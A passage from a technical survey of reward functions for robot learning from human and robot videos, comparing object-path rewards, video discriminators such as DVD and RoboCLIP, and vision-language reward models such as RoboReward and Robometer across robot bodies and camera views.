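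Task progress measures how many of a trial's three stages the policy completes, such as approaching, grasping and placing the object, so it can be higher than the success rate. On the letter task, the policy averaged 83.3% over ten trials. If the stages count equally, it completed 25 of 30 stages, and between five and eight trials were complete successes. A policy that relied on tracked object poses, as in Lum and colleagues' system, scored 43.3%. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to tracking errors on the real robot, so it shows an advantage of camera images as the policy's input, not of one reward over the other.

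They also tested the policies from different camera angles. The figures are average task progress.

| Camera in the test | Trained on side view | Trained on front view | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 83.3% | 23.3% | 96.7% |
| Front | 23.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| New angle | 33.3% | 30.0% | 53.5% |

Although the reward doesn't depend on the camera view, a policy trained on one view did badly from another. For a robot to work from several angles, the policy has to be trained for that too.

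### A generated path

All the methods so far need a video of the task to supply the target path or the finished state. *GenFlowRL* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to generate the object's path from a picture of the scene and a written instruction. The model learned from 12,000 simulated trajectories covering ten tasks and three bodies: a sphere, a UR5 arm and a Sawyer arm.

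From the generated points, Yu and colleagues compute the same average translation and rotation as HuDOR. The path-matching score is

R = 1 − clip((m_R − m_G)²/C, 0, 1),

where m_R is the object's motion in the robot's video, m_G is its motion on the generated path, C is a scaling factor, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. This score is only one part of the full reward:

- Before the gripper reaches the object, the reward is 0.25 × (1 − tanh(10d)), where d is the distance between them.
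- After the gripper has grasped or touched the object as the task requires, the reward is 0.25 + 0.75R.
- When the task is complete, the reward is 1.

The first and last parts depend on rules that the researchers wrote, such as where the gripper should make contact and what counts as finished. A new task needs new rules, even if the model can generate a path for it.

Yu and colleagues trained policies on ten simulated tasks, five with a UR5e arm and five with a Sawyer arm. When the UR5e followed generated paths, it succeeded 95% of the time at picking and placing a mug, pouring, and opening a cabinet, 80% at folding a cloth, and 85% at pivoting a peg against a wall. Im2Flow2Act, an earlier method that imitates such paths without reinforcement learning, scored 35% on folding and 45% on pivoting. On the Sawyer tasks, policies trained on the full reward learned faster and performed better than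 policies trained only on hand-written task rewards, so the generated path helps.

These are modest tests of transfer to a new body because the model's training data included both types of arm. But for four of the UR5e tasks, the example paths came from the sphere, so the arm was learning from a very different body.

The test with human videos is more limited. Yu and colleagues filmed five human demonstrations of each of four tasks, then had a real xArm7 carry out scripted movements that followed them. The reward rose steadily as the arm moved along the correct path. But they didn't train a policy on the real arm, and the scripted runs contained no exploration, so the test doesn't show that a robot could find that path by seeking the reward, or that failed attempts would score lower.

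The score may also struggle with rotations out of the image plane, such as twisting off a lid, as Yu and colleagues note. Measures of motion in a flat image usually have this weakness.

### The object's path can depend on the body

An object's path depends partly on the demonstrator's body, even though it doesn't show that body. If a reward required the blocks to follow, step by step, the path they took when the long stick swept them, it would penalise the gripper for most of its run.

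Waypoints remove the time limit but still restrict the order in which the gripper can move the blocks. If each waypoint gives positions for all three blocks, the gripper has to bring every block to the first waypoint before it moves any of them to the second. With four waypoints, it would make twelve short trips instead of three long ones.

The target robot may also be unable to follow the path. A person can tilt a jug further than some robot wrists can turn, or flip a pancake faster than a robot arm can move. Lum and colleagues end an attempt when d exceeds 0.25 m, which is a displacement of about 8 cm if the object is not rotated. A robot that lags further behind than this never gets to practise the rest of the task.

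Rewarding only the object's final position would let the gripper fetch the blocks in any order and at any speed, but it can fail when a task needs an intermediate step. Lum and colleagues tried this reward in simulation on their hardest task, moving a plate that lies flat on the table into a rack. The hand can't grasp a flat plate directly, so it has to pivot the plate upright against a fixed box first, spending a long time in positions that earn little reward. When only the final position was rewarded, the robot kept trying to lift the plate straight towards the rack and never learned to pivot it. Rewarding the robot for moving the plate along a smooth path generated between the start and end positions failed in the same way.

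An end-state reward also ignores what happens before the end state. A robot that carries a full cup on its side and then sets it upright in the right place would earn the same reward as one that spilled nothing.

A few waypoints are often a reasonable compromise. When Lum and colleagues reduced the plate's path to a few targets, the robot still learned the task, but more slowly, and it moved jerkily as each new target appeared. The waypoints should be ones that any robot would need, such as "plate upright against the box", rather than ones that only reflect how the demonstrator moved.

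### Helping the robot reach the object

A reward based only on objects stays constant until the robot touches one. Lum and colleagues therefore start each training attempt with the robot's hand posed like the person's about a second before the object moved. The reward still depends only on the object. In simulation, this starting pose was essential for the plate task. Starting from a resting pose, or from the correct hand pose but 20 cm further away, gave the worst results. Starting with an open hand above the plate was slightly better but still failed.

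The robot needs something like fingers, because the program matches its fingertips to the person's. A suction cup, for example, has no fingertips. The hint also steers the robot towards the person's strategy, even if another would suit the robot better. Adding a reward for following the hand throughout the task slowed learning and did not substantially improve final performance.

Dan's and Yu's teams reward a short distance between gripper and object, which works with almost any gripper. This reward gives less help, because it guides the robot to the object but not in how to grasp it. It also depends on the robot's body again, since the score varies with the point on the gripper chosen for the measurement.

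### Hidden objects

Hands hide the objects they hold, often at the most important moments. Lum and colleagues report that large pose errors caused by hidden objects were among the main reasons their real robot failed. Their system checks once a second whether the estimated pose still roughly matches the object's outline in the image, and restarts the tracker if it doesn't.

The error can also depend on the robot's body. Suppose a box is 80 pixels wide and a large hand covers its left half. If the program averages only the visible points, the average moves 20 pixels to the right while the box stays still. A thin gripper would cover almost none of the box and cause almost no shift. The reward would differ between the two bodies at the same stage of the task, even though it takes neither body as input. Trackers that estimate the positions of hidden points reduce this problem, but their estimates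 can also be wrong.

This weakness doesn't appear during training in simulation. GraphIRL, X-Sim and Lum and colleagues' system computed rewards from the simulator's exact object positions, so an object hidden from the camera could disrupt the demonstration or the final test but not the training rewards. Of the methods here, only HuDOR trained a policy on rewards computed from real camera images.

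### Tasks that are not about where objects go

An object-centric reward can't score tasks that depend only on how the body moves, such as sign language or dance, because no object moves in them. GraphIRL could learn to reach for a target only because one of its bounding boxes tracked the gripper.

In other tasks the objects matter, but their positions don't show whether the robot succeeded. Wiping a table changes how it looks without moving anything on it. A loose screw and a tight one can have nearly the same pose. A robot that squeezes an egg too hard earns full reward until the shell cracks. Contact sensors on the robot could measure the force, but an ordinary video of a person doesn't record how hard they pressed. An engineer has to set the force limit by hand or record the demonstration with sensors as well as a camera.

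## Scoring a robot video by whether it shows the same task as a human video

Anyone watching a video of a person wiping a table would recognise the task, even though object positions don't show whether the table is clean. Large datasets pair human videos with short labels naming the task, and a network trained on them can score a robot's video without tracking any object.

*Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020) used such a network as a reward. The network was an action classifier trained on Something-Something-V2, a set of 220,837 videos of people performing 174 basic actions, such as "closing something", with all sorts of objects. If the robot's task is to close a drawer, the reward is the score the classifier gives the robot's video for "closing something". Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy per task, then trained a single policy to imitate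 them all, given a written instruction and an image of the scene. In simulation, this policy learned a large share of its 78 training tasks.

The classifier's training data contain no robots, so nothing in its training encourages the same score for a hand and a gripper. It also can't score a task outside its fixed list of 174 actions.

### Comparing two videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network to judge whether two videos show the same task. Their domain-agnostic video discriminator (DVD) takes a human video and a robot video and outputs a score R between 0 and 1. A user can then specify a new task with one human video.

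DVD learns from triplets like those in time-contrastive training, but task labels decide the pairing: the positive p has the same label as the anchor a, and the negative n has a different one. The loss is the average over triplets of

−log R(a, p) − log(1 − R(a, n)).

A network that gives 0.9 to the matching pair and 0.2 to the non-matching pair has a loss of 0.33, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 1.39.

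An encoder turns each video into an embedding, and a small comparison network computes the score from the two embeddings. The encoder is pretrained on all of Something-Something-V2 and stays frozen, so the triplets train only the comparison network. That network can learn to ignore information about the body in the embeddings, but it can't recover information the encoder left out. This is a risk with robot videos because the encoder wasn't trained on any.

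With nine human tasks in the training data, robot videos would make up less than 5% of the total, so Chen and colleagues balance the batches. The anchor and the negative each have about an even chance of being a robot video, and so does the positive if its task has robot videos.

### Planning with predicted videos

Chen and colleagues used DVD to choose actions directly, without training a policy on it. In simulation, the robot plans like this:

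1. Sample 100 random sequences of 20 actions.
2. For each one, use a video prediction model to generate what the camera would record.
3. Score each predicted video against the human demonstration.
4. Pick one of the five best at random, carry it out, and repeat the process twice more.

The prediction model used for planning needs data from the test scene, so a "new" scene was new only to the reward. The model trained on 10,000 episodes of random movement for each simulated scene. For the real robot, the researchers collected about 75 hours of unattended movement across the training and test scenes.

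Choosing among a hundred candidates also optimises much less strongly against a reward than reinforcement learning does. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, note that a reward generally has to be more faithful the harder a method optimises against it. DVD's success in planning is therefore weak evidence that it would resist reward exploitation.

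### New scenes and new tasks

The simulated scene had a Sawyer arm at a table with a drawer, a faucet, a cup and a coffee machine. DVD trained on 120 robot videos for each of three tasks, half in the original layout and half in a rearranged one. The human videos came from up to 15 categories of Something-Something-V2, each with 853 to 3,170 videos.

The first experiment tested the same tasks in three changed scenes. One had new colours, another had new colours and a new viewpoint, and the last had a new layout as well. Adding human videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average. With human videos of six tasks, DVD beat Concept2Robot's classifier by more than 20 points when both used the same planner.

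The second experiment kept the original scene and changed the tasks. The robot videos showed the arm opening the drawer, moving something from right to left, or moving nothing. Neither the robot videos nor the human videos used to train the comparison network showed the test tasks. The figures are percentage success rates from three sets of 100 trials per task.

| Training data | Close drawer | Turn faucet right | Push cup away | Average |
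|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| Robot only | 67 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

Human videos clearly helped, but adding more categories did not always improve performance. Almost all of the drop in performance from nine to twelve categories came from the drawer task. Which actions are in the data may matter more than how many there are, and Chen and colleagues chose eight of the 15 categories for no particular reason.

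The tasks were also less new than they seem. The encoder had trained on all of Something-Something-V2, which has categories for closing things, pushing them from left to right and moving them away from the camera. Only the comparison network had not trained on these tasks. The standard for success was lenient too, since the drawer started open by 0.07 units and counted as closed below 0.05.

In experiments with a real WidowX200 arm, the researchers trained DVD on 80 robot videos for each of two tasks, closing a file cabinet and pushing something from left to right. They then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen.

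| Training data | Close the kitchen door (familiar task) | Push a box right to left (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Robot only, human demonstration | 5 | 6 |
| Robot only, robot demonstration | 5 | 8 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

Using six human tasks gave the best result here, compared with nine in simulation. Each figure is based on only 20 trials, so the order of the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

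These experiments show transfer to new scenes and, with the reservation about the encoder, to new tasks. They don't test transfer to a held-out embodiment, because DVD had trained on videos of each arm, the Sawyer and the WidowX200, before controlling it. In simulation, 20 robot videos per task worked nearly as well as 120, but Chen and colleagues never tested DVD with none. The closest evidence is Concept2Robot's classifier, which had no robot data and closed the kitchen door in 4 of 20 trials, no better than random actions. That classifier differs from DVD in other ways, though, so the lack of robot videos may not fully explain its poor result.

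### How the pairs decide what the network may ignore

DVD's loss mentions only task labels. If something else in the videos predicts the label equally well, the network can use that instead. Suppose the training data contain some of these pairs:

| Pair | First video | Second video | Same task | Same body and scene | Same object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person closes a drawer in a kitchen | The person closes it again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
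| 2 | Person closes a drawer in a kitchen | Robot pushes a cup in a lab | No | No | No |
| 3 | Person closes a drawer in a kitchen | Robot closes a drawer in a lab | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Robot closes a drawer in a lab | Robot pushes a cup in the lab | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Person closes a drawer in a kitchen | Robot opens a drawer in a lab | No | No | Yes |

With only pairs 1 and 2, the last three columns agree, so a network that compares bodies or backgrounds gets every answer right. This happens when all the videos of a task share one body or one room.

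The network learns from pair 3 that different bodies can do the same task. But in pairs 1 to 3, two videos with the same body always show the same task, so the network can still answer yes whenever the bodies match. Pair 4 removes that shortcut. The network could still get all four pairs right by checking whether both videos involve a drawer. Only pair 5 requires it to distinguish what happens to the drawer.

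Positive pairs therefore need to differ in everything the reward should ignore, and negative pairs need to match in those same respects. Leaving out either kind creates a bias. Without pair 3, for example, videos with different bodies would always show different tasks.

Chen and colleagues' sampling has a gap of this sort. With nine human tasks, six have no robot videos, so an anchor from one of those six always gets a human positive, but its negative is still a robot about half the time. For these anchors, labeling every robot video as a different task and every human video as the same task is correct for all the positives and about half the negatives. This gets about 75% of the pairs right without considering the task.

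Like the earlier bonus for having the long stick in view, this bias may do little harm when every candidate video shows the same body. It would matter more if someone used the score to decide whether the robot had succeeded, because a threshold that works for pairs of human videos could reject videos in which the robot succeeded. Drawing the negative from human videos whenever the positive has to be human would remove the bias.

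The labels can depend on the camera's position. Of the 15 categories Chen and colleagues used, six refer to the camera's view, such as "pushing something left to right" or "moving something away from the camera". These labels reverse if the camera moves to the far side of the table, so the output of a network trained on them has to depend on the viewpoint. A reward meant to work from any side needs labels that refer to something in the scene, such as "pushing the cup to the coffee machine".

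Near misses are also a problem for DVD because its negative examples come from other tasks, so none of them shows a robot that tried to close the drawer and stopped halfway. Liang and colleagues observe that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) describes how to add such examples without retraining. Its prompt for a general vision-language model can include written descriptions of likely failures and frames from reference behaviours with known rewards.

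### The faucet that would not turn

When the demonstration came from a person, the DVD model trained only on robot videos turned the faucet in 1% of trials, compared with 9% for random actions. The same model closed the drawer in 67% of trials, so its average was still 33%, above the 20% for random actions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the arm went to the same area every time, whatever the demonstration showed. This is plausible because the training pairs were all robot videos from the same two layouts, where comparing the arm's position might be enough to distinguish opening a drawer from moving nothing. A human video has no robot arm to compare, so the score may depend only on the candidate robot video. For example, any video that ends near the drawer might score 0.8, and any that ends near the faucet 0.3. A planner that maximises this score would send the arm to the drawer for every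 task.

High validation accuracy did not mean a model would do well on new tasks. The robot-only model had the highest validation accuracy, at 99%, but did much worse on new tasks than the model with twelve human tasks, which reached 89%.

Swapping the demonstrations is an easy way to test the score. With one human video and one robot video for each of two tasks, both robot videos are scored against each human video. The robot video that shows the same task as the human video should score higher each time. If the same robot video scores higher both times, the score doesn't depend on which task the human demonstrated.

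The fault is common. Concept2Robot's classifier did well on the cup-pushing task partly because the arm often pushed the cup away whatever the task was. *Human2Robot* (2025) found the same fault in policies that take a human video as input. The robot had to put a cube on one of two plates, and every baseline chose the bottom plate regardless of the demonstration. Tests should therefore include at least two tasks that start from the same scene, with results reported for each.

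### Later rewards that take a demonstration

Several later methods need neither task labels nor robot data. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) trains a reward function on unlabelled human videos to score how close an image is to a goal image. A simulated arm that was absent from this data learned faster with this reward than with one given only for success.

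*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes a reward from a video demonstration without training a reward model. It uses a network pretrained on instructional videos of people to embed the demonstration and the robot's whole episode. The reward is zero until the episode ends, when it is the dot product of the two embeddings.

That network had seen no robot manipulation, so the robot was a held-out embodiment for RoboCLIP. RoboCLIP used two animated clips of a hand and one real video of a person opening a fridge to train a simulated arm to press a button, open a drawer and open a door. Before any training on the true reward, its policies did two to three times as well as those from two adversarial methods, which also had a single demonstration but normally need many more. Sontakke and colleagues also chose the best policy from each run by its true reward, which nobody would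 have on a real robot.

RoboCLIP was not trained on paired examples showing which differences to ignore, and its policies copied the demonstrator's mannerisms. When a robot demonstration opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist, the learned policy also twirled, missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge. By contrast, *H2R-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated robot videos, counts a robot video as showing the same task if it keeps the goal, the actions needed to reach it and the visible contact with the objects. The robot can use its own pose and path.

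A dot product also grows with the length of the embeddings. If the demonstration embedding has length 1, an episode embedding of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9, while one of length 2 with a similarity of only 0.5 scores 1.0. Dividing the dot product by both lengths would avoid this.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a demonstration to measure progress instead of scoring whole episodes. Its network compares five-frame clips and learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. The negative examples include clips from other parts of the anchor clip's video and clips played backwards. Like pair 4 in the table, these share the anchor's body and scene, so the network has to distinguish them from matching clips by what is happening.

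During training, the program finds the reference clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. The robot earns a reward of 1 only if the match is strong and lies further along the reference than any earlier match, so it earns nothing for staying in a position that resembles the demonstration. After 90 practice runs with this reward, a real two-armed robot folded a shirt in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a reward given only for success.

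However, each reference was a successful run by the same robot, so scoring never required comparing two different bodies. Yang and colleagues warn that the score may be less reliable when the body or viewpoint changes a lot, and that it works poorly for repetitive tasks.

Changing the camera can make a model much worse at judging task progress, even when the robot's body stays the same. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a robot demonstration and a single image, and asked what percentage of the task was complete. When the image came from a different camera, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's error rose from 21.4 to 45.7, and its rank correlation with true progress fell from 0.73 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 with no loss of correlation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for this task. Its error rose from 10.3 to 15.2, and it wrongly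 called 11.7% of the cross-camera cases unanswerable, up from 0.1%.

Other researchers give the demonstration to the policy. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* (2023) names DVD as the closest earlier work and trains a policy that takes a video embedding as input. *HOST* trains first on pairs of videos from the same robot, then on a smaller set of human–robot pairs. This order might also suit a discriminator. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress relative to a reference video, but uses the estimate to pick which part of a demonstration the policy should see next. Its reference videos come from the same robot, as in RARM.

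### When to use it

A same-task score makes sense when a robot must do many short tasks, people can specify each one with a video, and the score is mainly used to rank candidate robot videos. DVD needs labelled human videos and a few dozen robot videos for at least some tasks. If no videos of the target robot exist, a pretrained encoder such as RoboCLIP's is worth trying, with someone watching the robot to decide when to stop training.

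DVD is a poor choice for precise work. Chen and colleagues tested it only on coarse tasks, and a score that distinguishes closing a drawer from opening one may not distinguish a closed drawer from a nearly closed one. For long tasks, rewarding progress along a reference gives the robot more guidance than a single score at the end.

The demonstration should match the robot's situation as well as the task. *RoboDemo* (2026) trains a scorer to choose references that fit the instruction and the starting scene. Macesanu and colleagues use the shortest successful demonstration because it tends to contain fewer retries. When the label depends on direction, the person should be filmed from the same side as the robot. The robot videos should also cover at least two tasks for each object, so that the task can't be identified from the object alone.

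## Training one reward model on many robots and cameras

Same-task scoring needs a video to specify each task. Since 2025, many researchers have used a sentence instead. They start with a vision-language model, a network trained on internet images and text to answer questions about pictures and videos. They then fine-tune it on videos of many robots to score a robot's progress or success from an instruction and a video.

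Most earlier methods impose invariance, for example by training against a domain classifier or erasing the robot's arm. The newer models rely instead on varied data, and their losses do not penalise leakage of information about the robot or camera. Researchers hope that with enough robots, tasks and cameras, the body and the camera will no longer help to predict the score.

### Five scores and invented failures

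*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of real robot videos. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot. The researchers took at most 1,200 demonstrations from each of its component datasets, because one lab's videos often repeat the same scene. RoboArena contains test runs of robot policies, with progress scores from human evaluators. It includes many real failures, but they all come from one setup, a Franka arm in a standard configuration called DROID.

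Each video has a score from 1, if nothing relevant has changed by the end, to 5, if the robot has met every requirement. The Open X-Embodiment demonstrations all count as 5, so the researchers had to invent failures for the other robots. They did this in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the new instructions, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the scores.
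- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stopped partway through the task.

This produced 45,072 scored examples, which Lee and colleagues used to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

The invented failures help the reward model transfer to other robots. Without them, every failure in the data shows the DROID setup, so a model can fit the data well by giving every video of another robot a 5. When Lee and colleagues left them out, the smaller model's average error on the test set rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. On the RoboArena videos alone, the error barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797.

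Giving every robot a similar mix of successes and failures also makes the reward model less likely to use a robot's body as evidence of success or failure. Suppose an arm hides the cup in the final frame, and the image is equally likely after a success or a failure. If 80% of one robot's training videos end in success and only 20% of another's do, the most accurate predictions are an 80% chance of success for the first robot and 20% for the second. Adding more videos in the same proportions would only reinforce this. With a similar mix for every robot, using the body would no longer make these predictions more accurate.

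### New tasks on familiar robots

The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples that a person has checked. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models on it, including their own two. The general models were:

- OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2;
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, previews of Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5;
- seven Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama 4 models from Meta.

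The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691, GPT-5 at 0.811, the smaller RoboReward model at 0.845 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.851. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped produce the labels. The ranking does not include the stronger general models released since January 2026.

RoboReward's training data includes every robot in its test set. The researchers split the data by task description, and all 23 datasets in the test set also supply training videos. The benchmark therefore measures transfer to new tasks, mostly with robots and cameras from the training data.

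Even so, the larger model's error ranged from 0.100 on pick-and-place videos of an xArm to 1.394 on videos of two xArms handling a towel. Compared with the same Qwen3-VL model before fine-tuning, its error was lower on all 17 datasets with more than 400 training examples, but on only two of the six with fewer. It was higher on three of those six, rising from 0.700 to 1.200 on one where a Franka does household tasks. These three datasets show a Franka or xArms, which appear in thousands of other training videos, so having many videos of the same arm did not guarantee an improvement. However, each has fewer than 100 test examples, and their tasks differ as well as their scenes.

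The camera's position made little difference on average. The mean error was 0.69 on the five Open X-Embodiment datasets labelled as filmed from the robot's viewpoint, and 0.65 on the 17 filmed from outside. This is weak evidence about how the model would perform with new cameras, because the training data include videos from all of these datasets.

### Comparing two attempts

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses far more training data, with over a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot. Some runs are counted more than once because several cameras recorded them. The data also includes RoboReward's training set.

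For a successful demonstration, the progress label at frame t of T is t/T. People often keep recording after the task is finished, so the researchers watched ten videos from each dataset to estimate where the task usually ends.

A failed attempt has no such scale. If a gripper carries a block halfway to the zone, drops it and knocks it back, elapsed time says nothing about progress, and someone would have to label every frame. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer therefore also learns from pairs of videos, with the loss

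L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

The first term is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking of the two videos. For each frame of the first video, the second term compares the model's predicted progress, spread over ten bins, with the label. The third term scores the model's prediction of whether the task is already complete at each frame.

The pairs come from three sources:

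- a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction;
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them;
- a normal clip and a version that runs partly or wholly backwards.

In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so recognising the lab isn't enough to tell whether the tasks match. The model receives exactly eight frames from each video, whatever its length, so that it doesn't treat length as a sign of quality. This should help slow robots, whose videos are longer.

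Comparisons also let the researchers include more bodies in the training data. They could not rely on the endings of 108,118 trajectories from a two-armed mobile robot or 37,030 videos of people in kitchens, so they used these only for comparisons, where the exact moment of completion doesn't matter.

But no pair trains the model to give two bodies the same score at the same stage. The failures also come from a narrow range of bodies. Seven datasets deliberately include both successes and failures, and each shows only one type of robot. Franka arms account for about 82% of their trajectories, WidowX arms for about 18%, and a Baxter robot for the rest.

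The choice of cameras also limits what the model can learn. For one multi-camera dataset, Liang and colleagues kept only views in which words such as "left" and "right" match the instruction. This avoids wrong labels but leaves out the reversed views needed to test whether the model can interpret direction relative to the scene.

### Three robots absent from the training data

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new videos from three universities. Three of the robots are absent from its training data: the SO-101, the Trossen and, judging by the list of datasets, the Koch. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the model's final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A tau of 1 means the rewards put them all in the right order, and 0 means they did no better than chance. The last two columns show results for the same method with different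 training data.

| Test videos | Robot in Robometer's data | RoboReward 8B | Robometer, RoboReward's data only | Robometer, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, 24 videos | Yes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Franka, 304 videos | Yes | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| xArm, 36 videos | Yes | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Two Koch arms, 150 videos | No | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Trossen, 27 videos | No | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
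| SO-101, 30 videos | No | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Trained on all the data, Robometer averaged 0.65 on the three sets with familiar robots and 0.64 on the three with new ones. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means about 82% of pairs are in the right order. This result is the best evidence so far that a general reward model can rank attempts by a robot it was not trained on.

In the last two columns, however, moving from RoboReward's data to the full set raised the average by 0.16 on robots in the training data but by only 0.02 on new ones, and the scores for the Koch and the Trossen fell. Most of these test sets are small, though, and each column comes from one trained model.

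The Trossen is also not entirely new to the model, because the same company makes the WidowX and the arms of Mobile ALOHA, another robot in the training data. "Absent from the training data" also does not cover pretraining, when Qwen3-VL may have learned from internet videos of any of these robots.

The test compares attempts by only one robot at a time, so a model that gave every Koch video an extra 0.2 would get the same result. The videos come from various camera angles, but the paper doesn't break down the results by camera.

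### Learning on real robots

Both teams also used their rewards to train real robots. In RoboReward's experiments, a WidowX learned to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. Lee and colleagues started with a pretrained policy and improved it by reinforcement learning, using only a score at the end of each episode. When a person provided the success labels instead of RoboReward, the robot reached 75% on the monkey task and 90% on the drawer task.

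In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 24 datasets of robots, human hands and simulations. They used the model's progress scores to choose which of a robot's own attempts the robot should learn to copy.

| Reward model | Robot | In its training data | Use of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | WidowX | Yes | Practice on the robot | From 5% to 50%, and from 10% to 80% |
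| Robometer | Franka (DROID) | Yes | Practice on the robot | From 20% to 85%, and from 20% to 70% |
| Robometer | SO-101 | No | Learning from recorded attempts | 2.4 times the success of the best alternative |
| Robometer | Trossen | No | Choosing recordings to copy | 4.5 times the success of the best alternative |
| Large Reward Models | Two unnamed robots | Unknown | Choosing recordings to copy | From 8–47% to 55–88% on four tasks |

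On the Franka tasks, the smaller RoboReward model reached only 55% and 20%, largely because it gave the highest score for moving the wrong object or dropping an object near its target.

However, every robot that practised with one of these rewards was of a type included in that reward's training data. On the SO-101 and the Trossen, Robometer only scored existing recordings. A policy that learns from recordings has far less opportunity to discover and exploit the reward's errors. The results therefore show that Robometer's scores are useful on new robots, but not whether a policy practising on those robots would exploit errors in the scores.

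Large Reward Models also compared several rewards in ManiSkill, a simulator absent from its training data. A policy that started at 55.6% success rose to 58.9% with the paper's progress score and 57.4% with Robometer, but fell to 53.4% with RoboReward 8B. The simulator's true reward gave 60.7%. Each figure comes from one trained policy, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.3 points across repeated tests, so the order of the top two could be due to chance. Robometer's training data, by contrast, included more than 70,000 trajectories of a simulated Franka in ManiSkill.

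### Invariance or familiarity?

The argument that scale produces invariance is that when hundreds of combinations of robot and room show the same kinds of task, a rule about the objects fits them all, while a rule about one gripper fits only a few. The instructions help because "open the drawer" means the same thing for every robot. Robometer's similar averages on new and familiar robots support this argument. So does an experiment in which including failed attempts in its training, rather than leaving them out, raised Kendall's tau by 0.16 on the new robots and 0.12 on the familiar ones. Most of the failures showed Franka and WidowX arms, so what the model learned from them apparently carried over to other bodies.

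The other possibility is that scale mainly makes the model familiar with common robots. A model with billions of parameters can learn a separate rule for each body, and if all those rules are right, its loss is as low as it would be with one shared rule. It may then treat a new arm like the most similar one in its training data. Almost all the robots in these tests have two-fingered grippers, so success on them is weak evidence that the model would work with a suction cup or a five-fingered hand. The small gain on new robots from the full dataset fits this explanation, as does RoboReward's higher error on some of its smallest datasets.

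Some of Robometer's transfer may come from what Qwen3-VL, its pretrained vision-language model, had already learned. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, uses a much smaller network on top of fixed image and text features. Its main contribution was creating artificial failures by running videos backwards. When Liang and colleagues trained ReWiND on Robometer's full dataset, its average Kendall's tau on the new videos was 0.01. It also did no better than chance, on average, on the Franka videos, so the new bodies were not the main problem. Variety in the robot data was evidently not enough without a pretrained vision-language model.

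The comparisons published so far change the number of robots, the number of videos and the share of failures all at once. A clearer experiment would keep the total number of training videos fixed and increase the number of different bodies, while leaving out one robot and everything that resembles it. If scale makes the model invariant to the robot's body, accuracy on the missing robot should rise steadily as other bodies are added. Accuracy should hardly change until a similar robot is added if scale only makes the model familiar with more robots. Ideally, the missing robot would be newly built, so that it can't appear in any pretraining data.

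The same experiment would work for cameras, where the existing evidence is less encouraging. In the tests described earlier, neither of which involved a new robot body, changing the camera altered ReWiND's rewards and made GPT-5's progress estimates less accurate.

### Failures from more bodies

*Position* argues that reward models need far more videos of robots doing badly. It tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine (a fine-tuned vision-language model), and a method that prompts GPT-5. When human evaluators preferred one of two attempts, the models agreed 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% on using tools. Guessing would give 50%. The models often kept raising the reward after the robot had spilled something or knocked something over.

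These percentages all come from RoboArena videos, so they don't directly measure transfer to another body. They do show that a reward can fail on one of the most common setups in robotics. If a model does badly on a new robot, the new body may not be the cause. Checking this requires testing the model on the same tasks with a familiar robot.

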